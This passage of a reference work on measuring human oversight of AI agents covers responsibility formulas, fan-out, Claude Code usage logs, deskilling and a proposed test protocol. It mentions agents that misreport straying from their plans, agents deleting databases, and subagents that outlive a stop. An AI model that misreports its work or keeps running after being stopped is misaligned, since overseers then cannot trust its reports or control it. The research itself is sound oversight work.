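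Some people stop thinking of corrections as extra work. One participant in the survey threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. An evaluator who asked only about satisfaction would miss that work.

### Why simulated users can't measure the operator

In InterruptBench, a language model that knew the right answer to each task wrote the corrections, the researchers checked that each was necessary, and the software delivered them on schedule. Every agent gets the same corrections, so the results are easy to compare. But the benchmark doesn't test whether an operator can notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and explain it in time.

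Suppose an operator notices 40 percent of an agent's wrong turns and writes a usable correction for 80 percent of those, and the agent properly follows 55 percent of the corrections. Then only about 18 percent of the wrong turns get fixed (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.55). If the agent properly followed every usable correction, it would score perfectly on responsiveness, but still only 32 percent of its wrong turns would get fixed.

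The simulated messages also cover only part of what real users do. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and meticulously corrects the agent's output. In "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave nearly all the programming to the agent, nitpickers accounted for 36.7 percent and people who changed their goal for 4.6 percent. An agent that handles new requirements well may still frustrate someone who has to repeat the original one.

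Testing with real operators includes their skill in the measurement again, but makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to them. The blind rewrites in the image study suggest a way to find out. Whenever an operator sends a correction, the evaluator can copy the run and send the copy a message that gives no details instead, such as "That isn't right, try again." If the copies recover as often as the original runs, the operators helped by noticing the problems, but the details of their corrections added nothing.

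## How much of the outcome depends on the operator

An operator can catch errors and send good corrections without changing the result much, for example because the agent would have fixed the same errors anyway. Affecting the outcome is the last requirement for control, and it needs its own measure. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring a person's part in the outcome as a share between 0 and 1.

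### Influence as leftover uncertainty

The measure is built on entropy, which describes how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 97 percent of the time has an entropy of only about 0.19 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong. The formula adds up a term for each possible outcome, where p is the outcome's probability:

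H = −Σ p log₂ p

Douer and Meyer compare the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows what the automation did with the uncertainty there was to begin with:

Operator's share = H(outcome, given everything the automation contributed) ÷ H(outcome)

The automation's contribution includes the information it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The operator's share is 0 if an observer who knows all this can predict the outcome perfectly, and 1 if the knowledge doesn't help predict it. Douer and Meyer call this share causal responsibility, to distinguish it from a person's duties and from legal or moral blame.

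Suppose an agent proposes option A or option B equally often, and the operator reverses 3 percent of the proposals at random. Each option still happens half the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. An observer who knows the proposal can predict the outcome with 97 percent accuracy, which leaves 0.19 bits of entropy. The operator's share is the remaining entropy divided by the total, or about 0.19.

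If the agent was right 97 percent of the time, these reversals reduce its accuracy to about 94 percent. Another operator might raise it to 100 percent by reversing only the agent's mistakes. As long as the mistakes are evenly split between A and B, that operator's share is also 0.19, because the share measures how much influence an operator has and not whether the influence is good.

The formula can also miss an operator's influence. An operator who reversed every proposal would have a share of 0, because an observer could always predict the outcome from the proposal. The formula counts only the operator's choices that can't be predicted from the automation's output.

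Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets but lets a person decide whether to fire. They assumed that the person had some independent information and combined it with the weapon's classification as well as possible. If the weapon's sensitivity (d′) was more than twice the person's, the person's share was below 20 percent, even though the person could overrule every classification. The share was the same whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless someone stopped it, because the model ignores time. This is a serious omission, because a person with five seconds to object has less control than one who must approve before the weapon can fire.

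### Calculated, measured and felt influence

People don't combine information perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how far they depart from the model by having 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classifier's output. The heights of good and defective items overlapped a lot for half the students, which made their own judgement weak, and less for the other half, which made it strong. Each student made 100 decisions with a weak classifier and 100 with a strong one, and half of each set was practice.

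| Student's own judgement | Classifier | Share predicted for ideal use | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap came when students with weak judgement used the strong classifier. They relied on themselves far more than they should have, which made their decisions worse. With the classifier's help, their sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone. They would have done better to follow the light every time, which would have reduced their share to zero.

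A second experiment, with 30 students, repeated this combination and measured a share of 43 percent. The same students also used an equally sensitive classifier with a much lower threshold for raising an alarm. It flagged almost every defective item but also 65 percent of the good ones. The model predicted a 73 percent share for the students with this classifier, and they took 85 percent. A person can therefore have good reason to overrule a more capable system if its designers weighed the possible mistakes differently than that person would.

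The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Those with weak judgement averaged 4.3 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. Across the six combinations in the two experiments, average felt and measured responsibility correlated at 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. That conclusion seems too strong, because there is no way to tell whether a rating of 2.5 out of 7 is too high or too low for a measured share of 46 percent. The students knew which classifier left more of the work to them, but they may not have known how much. Their ratings also depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on their measured share.

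People can feel responsible without having a useful choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system left only one, two, four or all six of them available, depending on the group. People with a single option felt less responsible than the rest, while the groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Participants rated their responsibility just after the final emergency, in which every option led to a crash, though they may have had the whole session in mind. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect by offering people pseudo-choices.

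### Who gets the blame

People who watch an operator may judge the operator's influence differently than the operator does. In Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 30 students did the inspection task while 30 others watched from behind. The students doing the task all had weak judgement, and with the strong classifier they again took a much larger share than the model predicted, 49 percent instead of 12 percent. They rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one. The observers' ratings differed less, at 4.2 and 3.1, which suggests that they didn't adjust enough for the classifier's quality.

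*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory where sensors report when a milk tank is empty. The control-room operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators have some memory of which tanks they filled recently, but even when they think a tank still holds milk, the alert is right 99.8 percent of the time.

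Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. If an operator suspects that the tank is full, flushing it therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share of the outcome zero.

The researchers asked five employees to judge a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, because the operator could have consulted the supervisor in the story, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation doesn't include this cheaper check, but obeying alerts without checking loses only about 1.3 shekels per alert on average.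 Even a phone call would have to cost almost nothing to be worth making every time, so the shift supervisor's verdict looks like hindsight.

A share of zero describes how the operator handles alerts in general, since nobody can calculate entropy from a single event. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One estimates how much the person's own information, as opposed to the system's, shaped their view of the situation. The other scores how reasonable their action was, given what they knew:

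Reasonableness = e^(expected value of the action taken − expected value of the best action)

The dairy operator would score 1, the maximum, despite the ruined milk. The score for an action worse than the best one depends on the units. If its expected value is 2,000 shekels lower, it scores 0.14 when the evaluator counts in thousands of shekels and practically zero when they count in single shekels. Evaluators therefore need to agree on a scale before they know whom it will favour.

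### Meaningful human control

A person's share of influence doesn't show whether the system serves that person's purposes. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase that became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. An influential account by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets two conditions for such control. The system must track the relevant human reasons, meaning it would behave differently if those reasons were different. At least one person who designs or operates the system must also understand it and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

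Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the idea into something researchers can measure. They divide it into three parts.

| Part | What it means | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | The person feels in control | A questionnaire, and how content people were with four of the decisions when they saw them again |
| Normative control | The team follows rules set by an outside authority | The share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse judged to fit the guidelines |
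| Moral control | The team acts on the person's own values | A score from −1 to 1 for how well decisions matched values the person had stated earlier |

They tested these measures in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background. The participants played physicians in a pandemic and had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds available. They first worked alone and then did three more rounds, in random order, with an AI agent. In one round, the agent gave advice. In another, the participant assigned some of the patients to it. In the remaining round, it made every decision, using the guidelines and the participant's stated values.

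Overall, 54 percent of decisions followed the guidelines. The proportion was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients, followed by when the agent advised the participant. It was lowest when either one decided alone, with no significant difference between the two. More simulated patients survived when the agent advised or shared the work than when it decided alone.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found no significant differences between the arrangements in self-rated control or contentment with the decisions. They did find differences in related ratings, such as how much moral strain people felt, which was lowest when the agent decided everything. They still conclude that their measures of subjective control are sensitive enough to detect differences between the arrangements.

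The measure of normative control also tracks only how well the team performed by the standard of someone's guidelines, not whether the person caused that performance. Participants followed the guidelines least when they worked alone, even though that was when they had the most control in the ordinary sense. They may have lacked skill or practice, especially since everyone did the solo round first.

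Moral control stayed close to zero in every round. The researchers attribute this to how they asked about values, which was through short questions on whether factors such as age or marital status should affect who gets a bed. Their results suggest that the scoring may also have contributed. When the agent made all the decisions, its formula included the participant's stated values, but the average score was still −0.14. The formula gave more weight to symptoms and beds were scarce, so even an agent that took someone's values into account could appear to ignore them.

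### Why the formula doesn't fit agents well

Unlike the triage measures, Douer and Meyer's formula gives a single number that an evaluator could in principle calculate from logs. However, its assumptions suit tasks with rectangles and coloured lights better than they suit AI agents.

The calculation requires statistics that stay stable over time. Suppose an operator accepts every proposal in March and, after a change of policy, reverses every proposal in April. The operator's share is 0 in each month because the proposals fully predict the outcome. If the agent proposes A and B equally often and the evaluator pools the two months, the proposals no longer predict the outcome and the share becomes 1. Douer and Meyer recognise this problem and suggest repeating the calculation at different times to check whether the result stabilises. The students made 50 comparable decisions with each classifier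 after practising, but an agent may change through an update, or through compaction during a run, long before its operator has made that many.

The evaluator also needs a fixed list of possible outcomes, because the operator's share depends on how finely the evaluator divides them. This is the case, for example, when an operator refuses 3 percent of an agent's proposals at random, about the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts, and nothing happens after a refusal.

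| Outcomes the evaluator distinguishes | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| The agent acts, or nothing happens | 1.00 |
| Option A, option B (equally likely), or nothing | 0.17 |
| One of 1,024 equally likely actions, or nothing | 0.02 |

The operator does the same thing in all three rows. An agent that can write any command or email has no natural list of outcomes, so the evaluator's choice of categories could produce almost any result. Entropy also doesn't measure what is at stake. Refusing to let an agent delete a database counts the same as refusing to let it rename a file, if both are equally likely.

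The third assumption, that the automation's contribution can be separated from the operator's, fails for almost any agent that takes instructions. If an operator asks for a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros and accepts the agent's first suggestion, that suggestion predicts the booking perfectly, so the operator's measured share of the outcome is zero, even though they chose the city and the price limit. The operator's share can also be overstated. If the operator instead replies "somewhere quieter, please", the result depends partly on how the agent interprets and follows the correction. An evaluator who recorded only the first suggestion would credit the operator with all of the change, including any random variation in the agent's second search.

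### Control through limits set beforehand

The hotel booking illustrates the more general objection that operators can exercise much of their control before the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that approving each action defeats the purpose of delegating, and that reviewing the overall pattern of actions often comes too late to prevent harm.

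The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without seeing anything wrong.

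Baum and colleagues propose that the operator give the agent a written "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. After each period of work, the operator inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. They present this as an addition to live intervention, because the agenda specifies when a person has to step in. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment. They accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless training or software makes the agent respond to it.

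If the research leader writes a good agenda and never needs to intervene, the agent's choices predict every outcome, and her share under Douer and Meyer's formula is close to zero. She would get the same score if she had accepted the default settings and left the agent unattended.

Participants in the triage study had only limited control in advance. They answered a few questions, which the researchers' formula turned into instructions, but they could not write, test or revise their own limits. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that control exercised in advance "contributes little" to meaningful human control, but for this reason their result may not count against Baum and colleagues. The arrangement that followed the guidelines best divided the patients between people and the agent, and it included the kind of handover rule that Baum and colleagues recommend. The agent alerted the participant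 when a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than it had judged right, and it returned patients whose scores were nearly equal. Participants also chose which patients to delegate, so the experiment can't show how much the handover rule helped.

One way to credit an operator for setting limits is to count the options those limits remove. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops a measure of this kind for cars and robots that share a space, based on how much one party reduces the moves available to another. Applied to an AI agent, the measure would capture an operator's limits even if the operator never intervened. But it would also count limits on actions the agent would never have taken.

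Comparing what happens under different limits is more informative. According to the idea of tracking, an agent that responds to its operator's reasons should behave differently when the operator changes the agenda. An evaluator could make identical copies of the research leader's mailbox and run the agent on some with her limits and on others with the default settings. Repeating each version would show how much the results vary by chance. The research leader could also supervise half of the runs of each kind. The invented figures below show how many of 100 student requests the agent declines.

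| | Nobody supervises | The research leader supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Default limits | 30 | 18 |
| Her own limits | 2 | 1 |

Without supervision, her limits prevent 28 refusals. Her supervision prevents 12 under the default limits but only one under her own, because her limits leave little to correct. Someone who studied only her interventions during normal use would credit her with preventing just one refusal.

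Together, her limits and supervision prevent 29 refusals, but the credit each gets depends on which the evaluator adds first. Adding the limits first credits them with 28 and supervision with one, while adding supervision first credits it with 12 and the limits with 17. Reporting all four results is better than forcing them into two shares.

Entropy could also summarise the effect of the limits. If each set applies to half of the unsupervised runs, knowing which one applies removes about 19 percent of the uncertainty over whether the agent will decline a request. The figure would be the same if her limits had raised refusals from 2 to 30, so the evaluator still has to ask her beforehand what she wants, and count side effects such as a calendar with no time left for research.

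The measured effect of an operator's rules also depends on the baseline. Almost any sensible rules will look valuable if the baseline is an agent with no limits, but a careful operator may add little to a product with good default settings. Some of the most important limits will make no difference in most runs. A rule against sending unpublished manuscripts to journalists has no effect in a week when no journalist asks for one, so to test it the evaluator has to put such a request in the copied mailboxes.

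## Supervising long runs and many agents

The experiments described so far mostly paired one operator with one agent and kept the operator at the screen. Many people now run several agents at once or leave one working overnight, so they can't watch everything and have to decide what to check. Robotics researchers faced this problem about twenty years ago, when robots became independent enough for one person to manage several, and they developed a way to estimate how many a person could handle.

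### How many agents one person can manage

The estimate uses two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define for robots. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it to restore its performance. While one robot works unattended, the person can deal with others. The largest number of robots they can manage in this way is the fan-out:

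Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a coding agent works well for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its operator's attention. During those 12 minutes the operator has time for four other agents, so the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5.

The formula assumes that the agents are all alike and that none depends on another's work. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can go unattended for as long as the person needs to deal with the others. If three agents need 3 minutes each and a fourth can go only 5 minutes unattended, one person can't supervise all four, because the first three take 9 minutes. Independence is also hard to guarantee, since one coding agent can change a file that another relies on.

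Neglect time is difficult to measure. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest timing either how long a robot makes progress on its own or how long it works before the user gives it another instruction. The second measure depends partly on trust, because a user who doubts the robot will step in sooner and make it look less independent than it is. A slower robot can also go unattended for longer because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time improves even though it gets less done.

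The robot in their main example drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. An AI agent that has gone wrong may carry on, so the time until it next asks for something may overstate its neglect time. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's company blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Applied to the example, a ninefold increase would raise the neglect time from 12 minutes to 108 and the fan-out from 5 to 37, even though the agent might still misunderstand its task just as often. Auto mode's classifier can catch some misunderstandings because it also compares actions with what the user asked for, and one user told Vorwerck that it had stopped an agent that was drifting from the original request. But it could still miss a mistake that looks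 like part of the requested work.

Average neglect time also hardly reflects rare disasters. If an agent deletes a database in the first minute of one run in a hundred, its average barely changes, but its operator still shouldn't leave it alone for 12 minutes with access to the database.

### Waiting, switching and failing to notice

The basic formula describes an operator who attends to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

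Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. The operator also has to remember what the agent was doing, which makes the interaction longer. If this takes a minute, each interaction in the example lasts 4 minutes instead of 3, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 12/4 + 1 = 4. If each agent also waits half a minute in a queue and another minute and a half before the operator notices it, the fan-out falls to 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

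Even this assumes that the operator can work without a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the original example, each agent takes 3 of every 15 minutes, or 20 percent of the operator's time, so a 70 percent limit would allow only three agents, before counting any waiting.

To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The drones' schedule came in four versions, each used by three people. The first was a table and the second a timeline. The third also marked upcoming busy periods and suggested how to relieve them. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by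 themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Including the time drones spent waiting for an operator lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36 percent even with the most automated version, and by up to 67 percent with the others. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the busier one.

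The version with suggestions caused particular trouble because its users became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and lost track of drones that needed help immediately. A dashboard for AI agents could have the same effect if it keeps suggesting small improvements to the operator. But only three people used each version, so one or two of them could have produced much of the difference between versions. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a drone as unnoticed whenever it needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, although some of those operators may have been thinking.

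All 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) reported extra work in coordinating and monitoring several coding agents. One, who ran three sessions, sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. Another stuck to a single screen to keep track of the agents. A third found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries, which saves time but makes the operator depend on the agents' own accounts.

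Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He also described an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for review. His team gives overnight jobs a measurable target so the agent can measure its progress. The target reduces the need for supervision only to the extent that it captures what the team wants. When Claude Code reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, Zhou checks each review before it goes out.

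### What the usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using Claude Code usage records. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

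Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That makes sense, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder instead concluded from the figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91 percent of turns alone.

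The figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

Selection may matter too, because the heaviest users may have differed from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day, while others tried the product and gave up. Turn length could also account for the rise in interruptions. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, interrupting 9 percent of them produces the same number of interruptions per minute of work as interrupting 5 percent of the shorter turns.

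Users may interrupt an agent even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The agent also stops itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. These questions can bring the operator back at a useful moment, but an agent can ask only about problems it recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time.

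By the summer, many users had given their agents very broad permissions. Anthropic reported in August that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. It added that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. The wording leaves unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share who gave nearly unlimited permission could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost half of users. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions skip the checks from the start.

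In August, Anthropic then made auto mode the default in Claude Code for users who don't change their settings, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Records from after these changes will probably show far more automatic approval among beginners, but this will reflect Anthropic's decision more than beginners' trust in the agent.

### One interruption rate, several explanations

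Supervision is hard to measure mainly because logs record what operators did but not what they should have done. The invented figures below show how an interruption rate can rise from 5 to 9 percent, or fall to 2 percent, for opposite reasons. Each row covers 100 turns.

| | Turns that go wrong | Wrong turns interrupted | Good turns interrupted | Interruption rate | Wrong turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
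| At first | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 4 |
| The operator watches more closely | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9% | 0 |
| The agent gets worse | 16 | 8 | 1 | 9% | 8 |
| The agent gets better | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| The operator stops paying attention | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 7 |

Closer watching and a worse agent produce the same rate, but the operator misses no mistakes in the first case and eight in the second. Likewise, an operator who has good reason to trust an improved agent can look like one who has stopped paying attention.

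To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs reviewers to judge which turns went wrong in a random sample that includes turns nobody interrupted. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the operator stepped in, since an interruption would make a turn look faulty. The evaluator should also record how difficult each task was, how long the turns lasted, and whether the operator had the agent on screen. Refused permissions and rejected plans should count alongside interruptions, because a change of settings can turn one kind of intervention into another.

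Outcomes also help explain changes in how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent is probably a more natural explanation for this than inattentive users. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, so a mistake that neither the employee nor Claude noticed would count as a success.

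### Control before the run begins

Logs of interruptions also miss what people do before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee coding agents. Much of the work took place in advance, when developers wrote standing instructions about the project. One kept a deny list to stop the agent from deleting certain things, while others accepted the default settings.

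Developers then worked out a plan with the agent, questioning its choices and breaking large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial code and gave it to the agent to build on. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed. A human colleague would infer many requirements that an agent might miss, but spelling everything out could take longer than doing the job themselves.

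The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. Some noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. One developer had found that redirecting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, and would instead stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

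The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. When they asked for a fix, they had to check everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

The developers used four shortcuts to save time. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But assuming that the agent followed its plan is risky, because agents that stray from their plans tend to write reports that match the plan anyway. Relying on passing tests would have missed every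 silent defect in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because all of those defects passed the supplied check. And developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects stop checking its work where they are least able to spot a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all had used agents for small tasks in 2025. The study therefore provides little evidence about overnight runs, where monitoring could matter more. But it shows that real operators set limits beforehand, as the research leader did with her mailbox. A low interruption rate may therefore partly reflect good preparation.

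Newer usage data fit this division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. These percentages count all decisions equally, but a bad choice about how to do something, such as an experiment's sample size, can ruin the result.

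The model also rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. Experts delegated more, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, 15 percent of the experts' still ended in a success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4 percent of the novices'. Part of this could be circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, knowing the subject very likely helps people supervise agents, so it would be a problem if supervising them made people forget the subject.

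### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem one of the "ironies of automation". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises her argument that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial but leaves people less likely to have the manual skills for it. Once a machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator gets little practice in those skills but still has to take over in difficult cases, when the workload is likely to be high.

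Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that people who learn a job with agents may never acquire the skill. They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired or deskilled operator approves work too easily, and if developers train models on those approvals, the models learn to produce confident, easily skimmed reports, which encourage operators to check even less.

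The argument combines two problems that need different remedies. People lose concentration during a long session, and may lose skill over months or years. The study of 1,053 testers gives some evidence of lost concentration, since they caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Rest or shorter shifts might fix that, but they won't supply knowledge that someone has forgotten or never had.

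The evidence for long-term loss of skill among people who supervise agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, along with developers' accounts of losing touch with their work. They also rely on the interviews with the 17 developers, which Passi helped write up. Those interviews show that developers feel distant from code they didn't write, but they don't show that these developers used to be better at finding faults in it.

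In the June usage data, success rose a lot between novices and people with intermediate knowledge, but only modestly from there to experts. An expert whose knowledge fades a little may therefore supervise almost as well as before, while a beginner who lets the agent do everything may never learn enough to supervise it effectively. However, these data measure whether sessions succeeded, and catching a rare, subtle fault could require much more expertise.

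Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. Users interrupt agents more as they gain experience, which could mean that people do learn to supervise. But this evidence covers only a few months and doesn't show what the experienced users missed.

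Anthropic's February study argues that effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than on approving every action. It warns regulators that compulsory approvals could cause friction without making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but it is probably right about approvals. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and someone who has to approve ten actions after every prompt has little time to supervise a second agent.

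Mitchell and colleagues don't want people to approve everything either. They would limit what an agent may do alone and save the operator's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The disagreement is about what an operator needs to be able to intervene. A working stop button and a visible log provide the means, but the operator still has to notice the problem and know enough to recognise it. Anthropic recorded the interventions people made, but not whether they could have made the ones they missed. Among users of Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, and Anthropic treats even these figures as upper limits.

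If skills do fade, operators can practise them. The National Academies cite research in which periods of manual work helped people retain their skills and perform better alongside automation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators regularly work without AI and write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether operators still catch them, though they warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

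An employer could test whether practice is worth the lost time by randomly choosing half of its developers to work without agents one day a week. After a year, all the developers would review the same finished work, containing the same planted faults. If both groups had improved since a similar review at the start, Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without practice would look less urgent for that job. If only the developers with regular practice had kept their skills, developers would need that practice to stay able to intervene, and usage logs don't show this need.

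## Combining the measures into one test

Most of the studies described so far test one part of control at a time. But an operator who can stop an agent within seconds when told to may never notice that it needs stopping, or may notice and not know how to correct it. To find out whether operators can control a particular agent, an evaluator has to test all the parts on the same people while they do realistic work.

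### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is this reference's own proposal. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately, but the combination is untested. The example agent tidies email for office workers and runs on copies of their mailboxes, so it can't do real damage.

1. Recruit operators like the real ones. Here that means office workers, including beginners, and nobody who helped build the agent. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) gives similar advice for cockpit tests in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). It recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flight hours and some with more than 3,000, and leaving out test pilots who helped design the equipment or the scenarios.
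2. Teach them only what real users would learn. GAMA warns that training which dwells on one alert can lead crews to expect that failure in the test.
3. Let them work until routine sets in. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what AI designers can learn from aviation, cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Sessions should therefore last well over half an hour and continue over several days, and most should contain no planted event.
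4. Plant events at known trouble spots, at random times. For the email agent, these could be a compaction that drops the rule "ask before deleting", a dangerous command in a permission prompt, and a subagent that keeps running after a stop. Add harmless events that look similar, to measure false alarms.
5. Ask for forecasts before some runs, chosen at random. For example, how likely is the agent to delete a message without asking? Leave the other runs alone, because the question itself may make people watch more closely.
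6. Require a stop and a correction. The operator has to notice the problem unprompted, stop the agent, and then get it to finish the job with the rule back in force. Keep watching after the stop to see whether it holds.
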